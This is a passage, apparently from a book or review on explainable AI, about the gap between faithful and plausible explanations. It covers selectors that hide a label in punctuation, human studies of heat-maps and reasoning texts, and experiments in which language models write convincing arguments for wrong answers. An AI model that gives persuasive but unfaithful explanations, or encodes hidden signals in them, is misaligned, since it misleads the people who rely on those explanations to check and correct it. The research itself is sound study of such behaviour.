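They therefore separate an explanation into causal attribution, the account of which steps caused a decision, and social attribution, the intent or purpose that people read into those steps. They drew on a survey by Miller (2017), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that showing someone a chain of causes isn't necessarily explaining, because few lay users could interpret it. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), psychologists use the terms slightly differently, treating social attribution as the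 kind of causal attribution that deals with social behaviour.

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation method faithful if it gives accurate causal information about the model's decision. It is also "aligned" if the model behaves the way readers infer from the explanation. Suppose a system answers questions by combining named components, and the one called "count" only checks whether an object is present. A diagram of the components would correctly show what ran, but the name "count" would mislead readers. Subramanian and colleagues had called such diagrams unfaithful, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg call them faithful but misaligned.

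Alignment depends on the task and on what the reader wants to know. Jacovi and Goldberg advise developers to find out what readers expect and then build the model to match those expectations, since developers control how a model works but not what people assume about it.

### Eight claims about a highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that a highlight could express. Readers might reasonably assume any of the first six. The last column gives examples of how a select-predict model can violate these assumptions, mostly drawn from the Trojan explanations and dominant selectors described earlier.

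| | Claim about the highlighted words | Highlight read as | In a select-predict model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They support the decision | evidence | A comma may only be a code for "negative" |
| 2 | The model chose them after deciding | evidence | The selection is supposed to come first |
| 3 | They are enough to make the decision | evidence or summary | "Disappointed" may be enough only because the selector reacted to "Iran" |
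| 4 | The model chose them without regard to the decision | summary | The selector may pick words to suit a label |
| 5 | The model chose them before deciding | summary | The selector may already have inferred the label |
| 6 | They include all the information behind the decision | summary | "Iran" is missing |
| 7 | Their pattern alone is enough for the predictor | neither | True if their position encodes the label |
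| 8 | They explain nothing | neither | True if the selector's real reason lies elsewhere |

A person who highlights a text to summarize it does so without an answer in mind, so that someone can decide later from the shorter version, while a person who highlights evidence has already decided from the full text and is pointing to support. No highlight can fully fit both descriptions, because claims 2 and 5 contradict each other.

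A highlight from a select-predict model may well satisfy several of the first six claims, but the design guarantees none of them. If the model works as intended, it selects words before it makes a decision, so claim 2 is false. But training exposes the selector to the task, and nothing prevents it from predicting a label first. In that case, the model effectively predicts, selects and predicts again, which undermines claims 3 to 6.

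Jacovi and Goldberg also reject claim 1 because selection comes before prediction. That doesn't seem to follow, since words chosen beforehand can still support a later decision. The comma is a better reason to say claim 1 isn't guaranteed.

A select-predict model could produce genuine summaries if its selector had no access to the task. Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no such model, and this approach would not suit every task. For example, a summary's relevance is doubtful when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

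### Predict, select, verify

Their own proposal aims for evidence instead. It reverses the order of the first two steps and adds a check:

1. The predictor labels the full text: ŷ = m_p(x).
2. The selector chooses a highlight, h.
3. The system runs the predictor on the highlighted words alone, and accepts the highlight only if the label is the same: m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

This guarantees claims 1 to 3, at least if "support" means that the words lead the predictor to the same label. The selector can't influence the decision with a hidden code or a well-chosen word, because the predictor has already made it. Explaining the decision also doesn't reduce accuracy, since the label always comes from the full text. But the predictor has to handle fragments, so Jacovi and Goldberg trained BERT on randomly highlighted texts as well as whole ones.

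A verified highlight shows only that its words would have been enough for the decision, and they may have had little influence on it. Suppose a classifier adds up the weights of the words it receives, with 1 for "superb", −2 for "slow", 3 for "Spielberg" and 0 for everything else. It labels a text "positive" if the probability of that label is above 0.5.

| Words the classifier receives | Score | Probability of "positive" |
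|---|---|---|
| "A superb but slow film, directed by Spielberg" | 2 | 0.88 |
| only "superb" | 1 | 0.73 |
| the sentence without "superb" | 1 | 0.73 |
| the sentence without "Spielberg" | −1 | 0.27 |

A highlight on "superb" passes the check, even though the label would have been the same without that word. Removing the director's name, "Spielberg", would have reversed the label. Of the 256 possible highlights of this sentence, 160 pass, and 32 of those leave out "Spielberg".

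Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the highlighted text does not cause the decision and that a highlight need not cover all the evidence the predictor considered. They guarantee, in effect, a good sufficiency score, measured by whether the label stays the same. Claiming that the highlighted words drove the decision requires further evidence, such as what happens when they are removed.

Highlights that make no sense can also pass the check. Feng and colleagues' one-word question, "did", would pass because the network gave the same answer to it as to the full question. Jacovi and Goldberg count that experiment as a successful use of their approach for debugging, since it showed what the network could base an answer on. This is fair, but the highlight only helps a developer who knows that it means "these words would have been enough".

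Jacovi and Goldberg say that people can only interpret these highlights as evidence for the decision, but they didn't test this, and their list of eight claims doesn't come from a survey of readers. A reader who sees "superb" highlighted next to the label "positive" could easily conclude that the word was the model's reason, which would make the highlight misaligned by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

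### Why this label and not that one?

Many highlights pass the check, so the selector needs a way to choose a useful one. Jacovi and Goldberg turned to the finding that people explain why one thing happened rather than another, which Miller considered especially important for AI. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In Miller's example, "because she was hot" is a good explanation of why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either.

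For a classifier, the foil is another label. Suppose the model outputs label c and the user expected ĉ. The user highlights the words that they think support ĉ, and the system runs the predictor on those words alone. If the output isn't ĉ, the user has learned that the model doesn't treat those words as evidence for ĉ, and the procedure stops there. If the output is ĉ, the system looks for the fewest extra words, h_Δ, that bring back the original label:

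h_c = the shortest h + h_Δ for which m_p((h + h_Δ) ⊙ x) = c

Here h is the user's highlight, and h_Δ must contain at least one word. In the Spielberg example, a user who expected "negative" might highlight "slow". The classifier gives that word a score of −2, so it also predicts "negative" from the highlight alone. Adding "superb" raises the score only to −1, but adding "Spielberg" raises it to 1 and restores the "positive" prediction. The contrast points to the director's name, which a highlight could omit under the simpler check.

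Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an automatic version, which can start from the longest highlight that gets the other label. They tried it on an article from AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. The article, "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit", reported that a software fault might reduce the company's handset earnings. The correct label was "Business", but BERT chose "Sci/Tech".

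Without the headline, BERT labelled the story correctly. Adding back any one of the headline's "Siemens", "Cell" (part of "Cellphone") or "Users" changed the label to "Sci/Tech". A developer would learn from this that the mistake depends on the headline, and that a single word there can outweigh the financial news in the story. The story itself also begins with "Siemens", so a second mention of the name was enough to change the label.

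If the story without its headline was the longest text that BERT labelled "Business", deleting one word from the full article would not have corrected the mistake. An erasure test that removed words one at a time would therefore have missed the headline's effect.

This is better evidence than a verified highlight alone, because adding a word changes the label. But it only shows that adding "Users" changes the label when the rest of the headline is missing. We can't tell how much the word contributed when the other two words were there. The published examples are a small selection of BERT's errors, and Jacovi and Goldberg didn't test whether people understood them.

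### What readers fill in

A contrast supplies one of the things people look for when they explain behaviour. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) describe four such things, using the example of a self-driving car that hit a wall. Dirt on the camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed a hidden bump threw the car off the road.

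| Concept | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal representation | How the system represents the world | The speed limit is 50 km/h |
| Representation causes | What led to that representation | The sign, the camera and the dirt |
| External causes | What affected only the outcome | The bump |
| Contrast case | A comparable case with a different outcome | A drive with a clean camera |

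A highlight gives only representation causes, and readers may guess the rest. Suppose a model labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and the explanation highlights "Mexican". Two readers might agree that the word mattered but disagree about why. One might think the model associates it with a country, and expect a different result for "Best Indian I've ever had!" The other might think the model treats it as a kind of food, and expect a different result for "Best fish I've ever had!"

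Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues recommend that explanations state the missing parts and let people try out changes, such as these two replacements. They call an explanation successful if the reader's understanding is coherent, which means a reasonable search of the model's behaviour finds nothing that contradicts it. They consider faithfulness useful for this but not necessary.

Coherence is a sensible goal for someone who mainly needs to predict the model's behavior, but it can't replace faithfulness, because many checks can fail to expose a false belief about a model, like the one about COMPAS and race. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues leave it to society or regulators to decide how long to keep checking. They also analyze invented examples, so their account predicts misunderstandings but doesn't show how common they are.

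### How people read a heat-map

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people correctly understand the word importance shown in a heat-map. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded according to its supposed importance to a sentiment classifier. The workers rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it was to the model, giving 7,500 ratings.

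The importance scores were random, so only a word's colour indicated its importance. Schuff and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that estimated each feature's effect separately and accounted for some workers giving higher ratings overall.

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so workers largely followed the heat-map. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and then fell. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise. Words in short sentences got higher ratings, and so did words that express strong feelings. The last result suggests that workers partly rated words by how much they would have relied on them themselves.

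One worker gave a full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why it would be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color". If a model did use punctuation as a code, a reader like this might disregard an accurate heat-map.

Schuff and colleagues ran two further studies. In one, 25 German speakers gave 3,750 ratings of explanations for a supposed fact-checking system. In the other, 60 people gave 9,000 ratings of English review sentences, this time with scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected ratings in all three studies. The effect of sentiment is less certain because it did not recur in the integrated gradients study, and the German study did not test it.

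Using bar charts instead of shading is an easy fix for part of the problem. In the third study, participants saw some of the sentences with a bar chart above the words, and the effect of word length disappeared, though most of the other effects remained. Schuff and colleagues also adjusted the colours to cancel the expected errors. This removed a drift in the ratings during the experiment, but replaced one distortion from word length with another.

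Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems to readers. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) recruited 100 people for a similar study with sentences from Wikipedia, reported in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. When the scores were random, a high score on the first word of a phrase such as "New York" could make the second word seem more important, while a high score on an unrelated neighbour could make a word seem less important. With SHAP scores, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead, so a developer couldn't easily correct for it with a fixed rule. The study also confirmed the effect of word length.

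### How people read a model's reasoning

Readers did far worse with written reasoning. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, they were barely better than chance at picking the earlier sentence that had influenced a later one. The texts were solutions to 15 school-level maths problems that both models had answered correctly, and all the participants had degrees. Levy and colleagues used only clear cases, where a language model had judged the original sentence and its rewritten version to be very similar or very different.

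Participants with a background in science or technology did no better than the others (28% versus 30%), and neither did those who already knew about reasoning texts. Participants typically spent 44 seconds on a question, and taking longer didn't help. Low effort is therefore unlikely to explain the results, especially as the best performers earned a bonus. However, the experiment covered only two models and one kind of problem, and its questions were about single sentences rather than the general course of the reasoning.

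The text itself may not contain enough information for anyone to do much better. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a solution to a maths problem changed the chance of the model's final answer:

A = Q − V

V is the chance that the model reaches that answer if it continues from just before the step, and Q is the chance if it continues from just after. Both estimates come from having the model finish the solution 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences saying its work might contain an error. The first made no difference to the chance of its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

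Du and colleagues then asked language models to find the steps that mattered. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score measurement noise allowed. Training a model for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong but much less when it was right. Reading a correct solution is therefore a particularly poor way to find out which steps produced the answer.

A text can also lead its readers to agree on a wrong conclusion. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's reasoning about medical calculations to other models, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. Agreement between the models' answers rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of the answers they agreed on were wrong. In a small study, 15 researchers tended to rate reasoning as clearer when it produced more agreement.

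People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to which format to use. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step text was more helpful for checking the answer. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to verify.

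## Deciding whether to aim for plausibility

People's approval is an unreliable guide to whether an explanation is accurate or useful, but developers may still have reasons to seek it. The dispute over whether they should is hard to follow because it covers three separate decisions. Suppose a highlight on "Spielberg" correctly shows why a classifier called a review positive. A developer could measure the highlight's plausibility by asking people whether it convinces them. The developer could also optimise for plausibility by looking for a method whose highlights convince more people. Or the developer could make the highlight easier to understand by adding a note that most training reviews mentioning Spielberg were positive, although readers may still think a director's name is a poor reason for the label.

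### Whose purpose persuasion serves

Jacovi and Goldberg showed that a highlight can hide a code in its punctuation. They considered fixing this by requiring highlights to look sensible, but rejected the idea because of what people want from explanations. People explain things to learn, to check what someone else understands, to teach, to assign blame, or to justify and persuade. Persuasion is unusual because the person explaining may want it when the person asking does not. Someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to know how it decided, and can then judge whether the reasons were any good. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore describe plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation.

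The conflict between faithfulness and plausibility matters most when the model is wrong. A faithful explanation of a wrong decision shows an innocent mistake, but Jacovi and Goldberg compare a persuasive explanation to a lie. In their film-review example, the model relied on the word "Iran" but highlighted "disappointed", so its error looked more forgivable than it was. They conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

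The comparison with lying doesn't require the model to intend anything. Developers who reward explanations for convincing people, whether or not the answer is correct, can foresee that some explanations will lead people to accept wrong answers, and they are responsible when this happens.

The argument seems weaker against a developer who only picks the most convincing of several faithful explanations, though that choice can mislead too. For "A superb but slow film, directed by Spielberg", such a developer, choosing among sufficient highlights, would probably leave out the director's name, the one word whose removal would have reversed the label.

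Optimising for plausibility also removes a warning sign. Jacovi and Goldberg describe users who don't know the right answer and decide how far to trust the model by checking whether it highlights roughly the text they would expect. A highlight on punctuation makes them cautious. This check only works if users still see the odd-looking highlights.

A developer still has to measure plausibility to find out which wrong answers come with convincing explanations. But if researchers keep and copy whichever methods score highest, they can end up optimising for plausibility, which is the gradual drift that Herman warned about.

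### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Three studies tested what happens when language models generate arguments for wrong answers. The first, *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024), used 500 common-sense questions, each paired with a wrong answer that was only slightly worse than the correct one. For the question "What does the government sometimes have too much of?", for example, GPT-3.5 generated an argument for "trouble". Crowd workers rated how convincing each wrong answer was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading a model's explanation.

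| Model that wrote the explanation | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The ratings are also noisy. The workers seem to have rated the same answers in all three cases, yet their average ratings before reading an explanation differed by up to 0.78, more than any explanation added. Ajwani and colleagues had also told the models to convince the audience that the wrong answer was "definitely correct", so the result shows what these models could do on request but not how often they misled people without being asked.

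*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 common-sense questions, half of them about social situations. For each question, GPT-4o argued for and against one correct and one wrong answer. People then rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), with five ratings for each answer in each condition. The table compares these ratings with earlier ones that people gave without seeing any argument.

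| Arguments shown | Social questions: correct answer | Social questions: wrong answer | General questions: correct answer | General questions: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but, more surprisingly, lowered the ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt something obvious when someone argues for it. The gap in ratings between correct and wrong answers shrank from 1.77 points to 1.03 on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the general ones. The arguments therefore made it harder to tell good answers from bad ones, on questions where people had needed no help.

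The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may account for some of the change. Those differences can't explain why a wrong answer's rating rose when raters saw arguments for it and fell when they saw arguments against it.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) examined trust and had the most tasks per person of the three studies. Its 205 participants each saw 40 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects. Each question came with an AI's answer and an explanation of two to five sentences. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on.

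People said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases, whether the answer was right or wrong. In these cases, their trust averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. People who said they had relied on their own knowledge distinguished right from wrong answers much better, with averages of 5.76 and 4.47, but they accounted for only about a fifth to a quarter of responses. The most persuasive explanations of wrong answers tended to cite sources or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional appeals were generally less persuasive.

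Fan and colleagues conclude that persuasive explanations preserve trust in wrong answers, but their design supports a slightly narrower claim. Every question came with an explanation, so we don't know how much people would have trusted the same answers without one. The average rating of 4.53 is only a little above the middle of the scale, and participants never had to act on their trust. Fan and colleagues had also discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy before the study began. Still, the explanations apparently didn't help people who relied on them tell right answers from wrong ones.

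In all three studies, the researchers chose the answer and a model then wrote something to support it. The explanations didn't describe how any model had reached a decision, so these experiments are evidence about persuasion, not unfaithfulness. Making explanations faithful would not remove the harm. For example, if a model wrongly diagnoses flu from a fever and a cough, a completely accurate account of its reasons would still sound right.

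### Changing the model or changing the explanation

In *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) made a more technical argument, mainly about medical images, that agreement with human explanations doesn't measure how well a method explains a model. They called optimising and evaluating for such agreement "sometimes harmful, and always ineffective" as a way to make models understandable, transparent or trustworthy.

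They argue against using agreement with human explanations as a measure, for the familiar reason that those explanations describe people and not the model. Wang and Wang make the same point with edge detectors, which trace the outlines of objects in an image. These outlines can look like a sensible explanation of an image classifier's decision even though they don't depend on the classifier at all.

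A 2024 revision of the paper is more useful on optimisation because it separates the model from the method that explains it. If developers keep the explanation method fixed and train the model until its explanations look more like human ones, they may well produce a better model, one that is right for the right reasons. Jin and colleagues accept this but say that only the model has improved. They compare the explanation method to a telescope, which doesn't get better when the planet it is pointed at changes.

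In their first version, they had worried that forcing a model to reason like people might reduce its accuracy. That can happen but isn't inevitable, since Zaidan and colleagues' classifiers became more accurate when they learned from human rationales. Such training doesn't always make explanations more faithful, as Zhong and colleagues' mixed results showed. Developers who use it need a faithfulness test to find out whether it has changed how the model reaches its predictions or only the explanations it presents.

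The reverse case is harmful, when developers keep the same model and change only the explanation method. The model makes the same mistakes, but more of them now come with a convincing explanation. Jin and colleagues point out that this also happens when someone picks the existing method with the highest plausibility score.

An invented example shows the cost. A model is right on 80% of questions, and its user would be right on 70% without help. The user accepts the model's answer when its explanation is convincing and otherwise answers independently. Let a be the model's accuracy, h the user's accuracy alone, p the share of the model's right answers that come with convincing explanations, and q the share of its wrong answers that do. The accuracy of the user and model together is then:

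a·p + h · (1 − a·p − (1 − a)·q)

The first term covers right answers that the user accepts, and the second covers the questions that the user answers alone.

| Method | Right answers with convincing explanations (p) | Wrong answers with convincing explanations (q) | Convincing explanations overall | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 82% | 84.6% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 79.0% |
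| C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |

Someone who ranked the methods by plausibility would choose C, which makes the user redundant. Only A, which has the least plausible explanations, lets the user and the model do better together than either does alone. If p and q are equal, joint accuracy always lies between the user's and the model's. Jin and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind for a user who either accepts the model's answer or decides alone. Real users also have options between these two, such as treating the model's answer as a second opinion.

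Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study that bears on whether a plausible explanation makes people accept a model's answer. In it, 35 neurosurgeons each graded the brain tumours on 25 scans as high or low. They made a first judgement, saw the model's answer and a heat-map, rated from 0 to 10 how closely the coloured area matched their clinical judgement, and then made a final decision. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that didn't.

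That is a large difference, but agreeing with the model could have led doctors to rate the heat-map highly, rather than the reverse. A doctor who had already reached the same grade as the model had probably looked at the same part of the scan, and so would give the heat-map a high rating. The causal analysis adjusted for how easy each scan was, but not for the doctor's first opinion. The evidence is suggestive, and most people would expect the effect anyway.

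Jin and colleagues' other main result is weaker than it looks. They found that, across 16 explanation methods, those with higher average plausibility also produced misleading explanations more often. But they counted an explanation as misleading if it was highly plausible and the model gave the correct label a low probability, so a method that makes all its explanations more plausible will produce more misleading ones almost automatically. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the methods also differed in faithfulness.

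### Plausibility as a warning sign

Both versions of the paper keep a role for plausibility. In the 2023 version, Jin and colleagues wrote that plausibility should not be the goal of evaluation, but that researchers could use it as a substitute for the human reader when estimating, without a user study, whether explanations would be useful. In the 2024 version, they weigh the harm from misleading explanations against the benefits and recommend against using plausibility as a criterion at all. They also propose reporting how many misleading explanations a system produces, alongside its faithfulness. But they keep the suggestion about estimating usefulness almost unchanged, so their position changed less than the stronger conclusion implies.

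The suggestion relies on a habit that people bring from ordinary conversation. If someone gives good reasons, we take it as a sign that their conclusion is probably right. For a model, this is only safe if its explanations are more plausible when its answers are correct. Researchers can measure that directly:

usefulness for checking answers = correlation between P and S

P is the plausibility of each explanation, which a program can estimate from its overlap with human rationales, and S is the quality of the model's decision. For 16 heat-map methods on a brain-tumour task, the correlations between P and S were around 0.3 to 0.4. An earlier study by the same group found no significant difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions on two medical tasks. A doctor using these heat-maps to catch the model's mistakes would therefore miss many of them.

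This is a better use of plausibility scores than ranking methods by their average, because it addresses what a reader could learn from an explanation that looks odd. But optimising for it has the same problem as optimising for the average. Jacovi and Goldberg's fake heat-maps, which looked sensible only when the model was right, would get a nearly perfect correlation even though all of them were false. A faithful method might score much lower, because models are sometimes right for strange reasons. For example, a classifier that relies on "Spielberg" to label a positive review gets the label right, but its explanation should still be implausible.

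Jin and colleagues guard against this by first requiring explanations to be faithful. A high correlation then means that the model's mistakes tend to have visibly bad reasons. If the correlation is low, users shouldn't rely on the explanations to spot errors.

### Understandable without being persuasive

Defenders of plausibility are concerned with readers who get nothing from an accurate explanation, such as the non-experts Riedl had in mind. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) notes that some philosophers think an explanation only has to be the correct answer to a why-question, while others think it also has to suit the person asking. The paper sides with the second group, arguing that companies and researchers build explanation methods mainly to meet people's expectations, and that there is no point if people can't understand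 the result. It admits that, on this view, a deceptive explanation might count as useful.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* treats plausibility as a prerequisite for understanding, since people make sense of an explanation by fitting it to what they know. It also holds that a useful explanation must be faithful. Several other frameworks call for both properties. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) considers both desirable but warns that an explanation that is only plausible may deceive people. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists plausibility as a requirement because it helps people accept and interpret explanations.

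*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that convincing explanations can lead people to follow flawed advice, and that overly complex ones can make them reject good advice. A doctor can harm a patient by ignoring a correct diagnosis because the explanation is confusing, as well as by accepting a wrong one because the explanation is convincing.

Much of this disagreement arises because the frameworks use one word for several things. The 2022 framework defines plausibility as agreement with the user's understanding of how the model works, which isn't the same as being convincing about the decision. *Unifying VXAI* says explanations should match human expectations, but under the same heading it also says they should be unambiguous and specific to the decision. A highlight on "Spielberg" could be clear and specific and still contradict what the reader expects. The case for clarity is very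 strong, but it doesn't support making explanations agree with people.

The claim that people need plausibility to understand is harder to answer, because some evidence supports it. When the neurosurgeons looked at a heat-map, they had to supply most of the explanation themselves. The heat-map showed a region and a grade, and the doctor filled in that the region was "enhanced" (brighter on the scan) and that enhancement indicates a high-grade tumour. If the model had highlighted healthy tissue, the doctor had no knowledge to fill the gap. Jin and colleagues report that doctors preferred heat-maps that missed important regions to ones that included unexpected regions, because the unexpected regions confused them.

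This is a good reason to improve the explanation, but not to drop the unexpected regions, since these may be where the model has gone wrong or found something new. Jin and colleagues distinguish an explanation's form from its content. If an alien wanted people to understand it, they write, it would have to speak a human language, but it would not have to use the words a human would have chosen. A heat-map could come with a description of what the model detected in each region, so that doctors don't have to guess. In the film-review case, the note about Spielberg's reviews in the training data explains why the name counted, so readers can decide for themselves that it shouldn't have.

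The distinction is sound but hard to apply, because every sentence that fills a gap for the reader is a new claim about the model, and it can be false. A model might highlight the enhanced part of a tumour without representing enhancement, perhaps because it has learned to react to brightness. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly warn that when a language model turns a technical explanation into ordinary prose, the text may overinterpret the explanation, leave things out or invent causes, and still be fluent. They suggest restricting what the language model may write and checking its text against the original explanation.

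### Explanations people can act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues (2026) want researchers to stop treating plausibility and faithfulness as the main goals for language models' self-explanations. They propose a further criterion, actionability, which is how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and take suitable action. A faithful explanation may not be actionable if it is too technical or irrelevant to the user's task. The highlight on "Spielberg" is faithful, and it is actionable for a developer because it suggests what to change in the training data, but it doesn't help someone choosing a film.

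They say that actionability depends on faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is in tension with their other main claim, that language models' self-explanations are "questionably faithful" but potentially "highly actionable". If actionability does depend on faithfulness, showing that self-explanations are actionable requires faithfulness tests that work, and they consider the existing ones unsuitable.

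Some uses of an explanation don't depend on how the model reached its decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that in medicine a language model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, who can check the evidence against the patient's records. The arguments need to be true and relevant, but they don't need to describe what happened inside the model. Similarly, a student who wants to know why an answer is correct doesn't need to know how the model arrived at it. But a developer who wants to repair the model, or a defendant who wants to contest its decision, needs to know how it actually decided, and for them an unfaithful explanation is worse than none. Anyone who offers an explanation as an argument should say so, because readers may otherwise take it for a record of the model's reasoning.

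Palta and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that showing people both sides protects them against persuasion. When people saw arguments for and against an answer, the ratings of wrong answers lost most or all of what they had gained from supporting arguments alone, but the ratings of correct answers fell even further below where they had started. The gap between correct and wrong answers was 0.97 points on the social questions and 1.46 on the general ones, compared with 1.77 and 1.94 when people saw no arguments. However, people could already answer these questions for themselves. A doctor facing a difficult case might learn something from the arguments that a person thinking about a dropped glass would not.

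Finding out whether plausible explanations improve people's decisions takes an experiment. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend comparing decisions made with and without the explanations, and recording accuracy, time, workload, and how often people override the model when it is right or accept its answer when it is wrong. To detect the harm found in the studies of wrong answers, the experiment must include many cases in which the model is mistaken and report them separately. If the model is usually right, the average over all cases could improve simply because people had learned to accept every answer.
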